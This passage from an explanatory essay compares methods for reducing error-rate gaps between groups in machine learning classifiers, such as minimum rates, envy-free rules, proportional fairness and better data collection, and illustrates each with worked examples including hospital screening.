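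How far that is depends on the setting. In the test case, every set of positive weights gives the original classifier, because each group already has its best rule. The method can narrow the gap further when one rule must serve both groups. The earlier lender that could not use income made 80 errors in the high-income group and 90 in the low-income group. If each error in the low-income group counts three times as much, refusing frequent movers adds exactly as much weighted harm as it removes. The lender can then refuse one in eight of them, which gives both groups 87.5 errors and stays on the frontier.

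The more common approach is to add a penalty for unfairness to the training loss. Tanji and colleagues tried this on three samples of census employment data, with women and men as the groups. As they gradually changed the penalty's strength, the models moved well away from the frontier, meaning that other models had lower losses for both sexes. The penalty was based on a measure called individual fairness rather than a gap in error rates, so the experiment shows that penalties can waste accuracy, but not how much a penalty on error rate gaps would waste.

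In tests on 102 census samples, the bilevel method reduced the same measure of unfairness by 14% compared with giving both groups equal weight, and accuracy stayed at about 76%. It also did better than minimax, which reduces the worst group's loss whether or not this narrows the gap the designer cares about. But a model on this frontier can still be bad for everyone if misses are much worse than false alarms and the training loss treats them alike.

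### Minimum rates

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes replacing the requirement of equality with a minimum level of performance for every group. For example, a hospital might require its system to find at least 75% of the cancers in each group. Making predictions worse for the better-served group would not help meet this minimum, so the hospital has no reason to do it. The designer chooses a separate threshold for each group, using the most accurate combination that meets the minimum.

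The paper shows this on the Adult data, where the ordinary classifier predicts a high income for far fewer women than men. Ordinary demographic parity raises the women's rate of positive predictions and lowers the men's. With a rising minimum, only the women's rate increases until it reaches the men's, and then both increase. A lower minimum can bring women to the rate they would have had under parity while leaving men's predictions unchanged. The same happens with a minimum true negative rate. The paper reports these results on training data because the test data would add noise.

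Closing a gap by lowering the higher error rate to match the lower one usually reduces accuracy more than moving both rates to a point between them, because the designer has to overrule predictions made with more confidence. This loss can grow quickly, as the test case shows.

| | FPR (A, B) | TPR (A, B) | Errors (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 10%, 30% | 70%, 90% | 200, 200 |
| Minimum TPR of 75% | 25%, 30% | 75%, 90% | 250, 200 |
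| Minimum TPR of 90% | 70%, 30% | 90%, 90% | 400, 200 |
| Equalised odds | 25%, 25% | 75%, 75% | 250, 250 |

Group B is better off with either minimum than under equalised odds. To reach a TPR of 75%, the designer flags 100 more people in group A, 25 of them correctly. This helps group A only if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false positive. But if a miss is that bad, the designer should flag everyone in group A, since each unflagged person has a 25% chance of having the property. A minimum is most useful as a rough correction for designers who trained their system for accuracy when they should have trained it to avoid misses. A regulator may also find it easier to check a TPR than how a hospital weighs its errors.

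Somebody also has to choose the minimum. In the test case, a minimum of 70% changes nothing, and one of 90% doubles the errors in group A. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* presents having to choose as an advantage, because it forces people to discuss how much harm is acceptable in a particular setting, but does not specify who should take part. Hospital managers pay for the extra scans and patients suffer from the missed cancers, so they may well propose different minimums. A developer deciding alone could pick one that the system already meets.

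Setting minimum rates of correct classification for people with and without the property can still cause levelling down. If the designer must find at least 75% of the people with the property and clear at least 75% of those without it in each group, only the rule required by equalised odds complies. If both minimums are 76%, no rule complies. The paper acknowledges that raising both rates at once may be impossible.

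A limit on a single error rate has the opposite weakness, since flagging nobody always satisfies a limit on false positives. Diana and colleagues therefore minimise overall error subject to the limit. On the COMPAS data, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in the group where that rate was highest. Limiting the rate to 5% in every group gave an overall error of 39%, compared with 44% when the limit was zero.

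### What each group would choose

Another approach is to give each group a decision rule that it would not want to exchange for a different one. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, borrow the idea of envy-freeness from economics, where it means that nobody would rather have someone else's share of the goods. A set of classifiers meets their standard if each group as a whole prefers its own treatment or outcomes to the alternatives, even if the results are unequal. In their experiments, this standard allowed more accurate decisions than parity did.

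A guarantee against envy is too weak to prevent levelling down, because it compares each group's procedure only with the other group's. Under equalised odds in the test case, the designer adds flags at random in group A and cancels flags at random in group B. If the groups exchanged procedures, each would still have 250 errors, so neither group envies the other. Yet both would be better off with the original classifier.

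Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) require that each group do at least as well with its own classifier as it would with a shared one that ignores group membership. Each group must also have no reason to prefer another group's classifier. The equalised-odds rule fails this test. According to *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025), Ustun and colleagues use a decision tree to split people by several attributes, such as sex and age, until the groups come as close as possible to meeting both requirements.

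Separate classifiers also have drawbacks. The decision maker has to use each person's group, which the law often forbids. A small group's classifier has little data to learn from, whereas a shared model can learn from everyone's data. A group's preference is an average, so some of its members may be worse off. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) instead requires that no individual prefer another's chances. This works when people want different things, such as different advertisements, but when everyone wants the same thing, as defendants want release, the only way to meet this requirement is to give everyone the same chance.

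### Sharing scarce places

When places are limited, helping one group can mean taking places from another, and minimax can then greatly reduce the number of cases found. The earlier clinic had 100 places and knew exactly who was sick in group A but only the 10% base rate in group B. Under minimax, it would find about 18 cases instead of 100.

Bachmat and Livni Navon suggest proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the groups' benefits. Transferring places is then worthwhile if one group gains a larger percentage than the other loses. If group A gets *x* places, the clinic finds *x* cases there and (100 − *x*)/10 in group B. The product is highest at *x* = 50, where the clinic finds 50 cases in A and five in B. They prove that there is an upper limit on the share of cases lost in this way, whereas minimax has no such limit. The clinic still finds a tenth as many cases in group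 B as in group A, and only better information about group B's members would change that.

### Better data

All the methods so far choose among rules that are possible with the existing data, but better data can make new rules possible. Suppose a hospital adds a question to its form, and the answers identify 100 of the 150 missed people in group A and 100 of the 150 wrongly flagged people in group B, without causing new mistakes. Both groups then have an FPR and an FNR of 10%, so equalised odds holds, and each group has 100 errors instead of 200.

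The right kind of data depends on the source of the errors. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* credits Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) with showing that groups can differ in noise, the part of the error that no model could avoid with the given inputs. When noise differs, equal error requires making predictions worse for someone. Chen and colleagues propose collecting more examples from the groups with high error. More examples reduce the error from learning on a small sample, but they cannot reduce noise. To reduce noise, the hospital needs new measurements or more accurate ones.

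Extra examples help most in small groups. Diana and colleagues show that the difference between a group's error in the training data and its error among new people shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the group's sample size. If a hospital has 400 records for one group and 40,000 for another, adding 1,200 records to each would cut this difference by about half for the first group and about 1.5% for the second.

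Later experiments suggest that more data alone often helps less than hoped. When Zietlow and colleagues used 16 times as many photographs, accuracy in the worst group hardly changed. Sometimes the problem is that the measurements are wrong. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* cites evidence that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, read too high for minority patients during the COVID-19 pandemic and so delayed their treatment. More readings from the same device would repeat the error. The paper also mentions systems that use predicted medical costs as a proxy for illness, and so underestimate the needs of people who have had less access to care.

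Collecting better data takes time and money, and patients may not want to answer more questions. Until it has the data, a hospital can use one of the other methods, provided that it doesn't treat the remaining gap as permanent.

### Gaps left by past injustice

A gap may remain because of how institutions treated a group in the past, and an efficient rule can leave that gap unchanged. If doctors paid less attention to group A's symptoms for decades, its records will be thin and the system will miss more of its illnesses. The group's members could reasonably object that the hospital is treating the results of its own neglect as a fact of nature. Equalised odds would not resolve this objection, since it would increase errors in both groups. Better records, or extra follow-up appointments for group A until the records improve, would at least help the people who were neglected.

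When an advantage is scarce, taking some of it from the better-off group can be justified. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* gives the example of college sport, where the most prestigious men's teams have received far more money than women's teams. Most colleges could not afford to fund every team at that level, so equality requires cutting some of the men's funding. Accurate cancer screening is different, because missing more cancers in men does not help doctors find them in women.

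Past injustice can also corrupt the labels, and then a method that avoids needless loss according to the records may still cause it. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* assumes that the labels are trustworthy. In the earlier hiring example, the records wrongly listed half of group B's good workers as failures. A minimax employer would hire nobody from B, because that gives the fewest recorded errors in the worse-off group, but it would actually make 50 errors there, compared with 20 under equal TPRs. Before choosing any of these methods, a designer has to find out whether the recorded errors match the actual ones, for example by rechecking a random sample of cases from each group.
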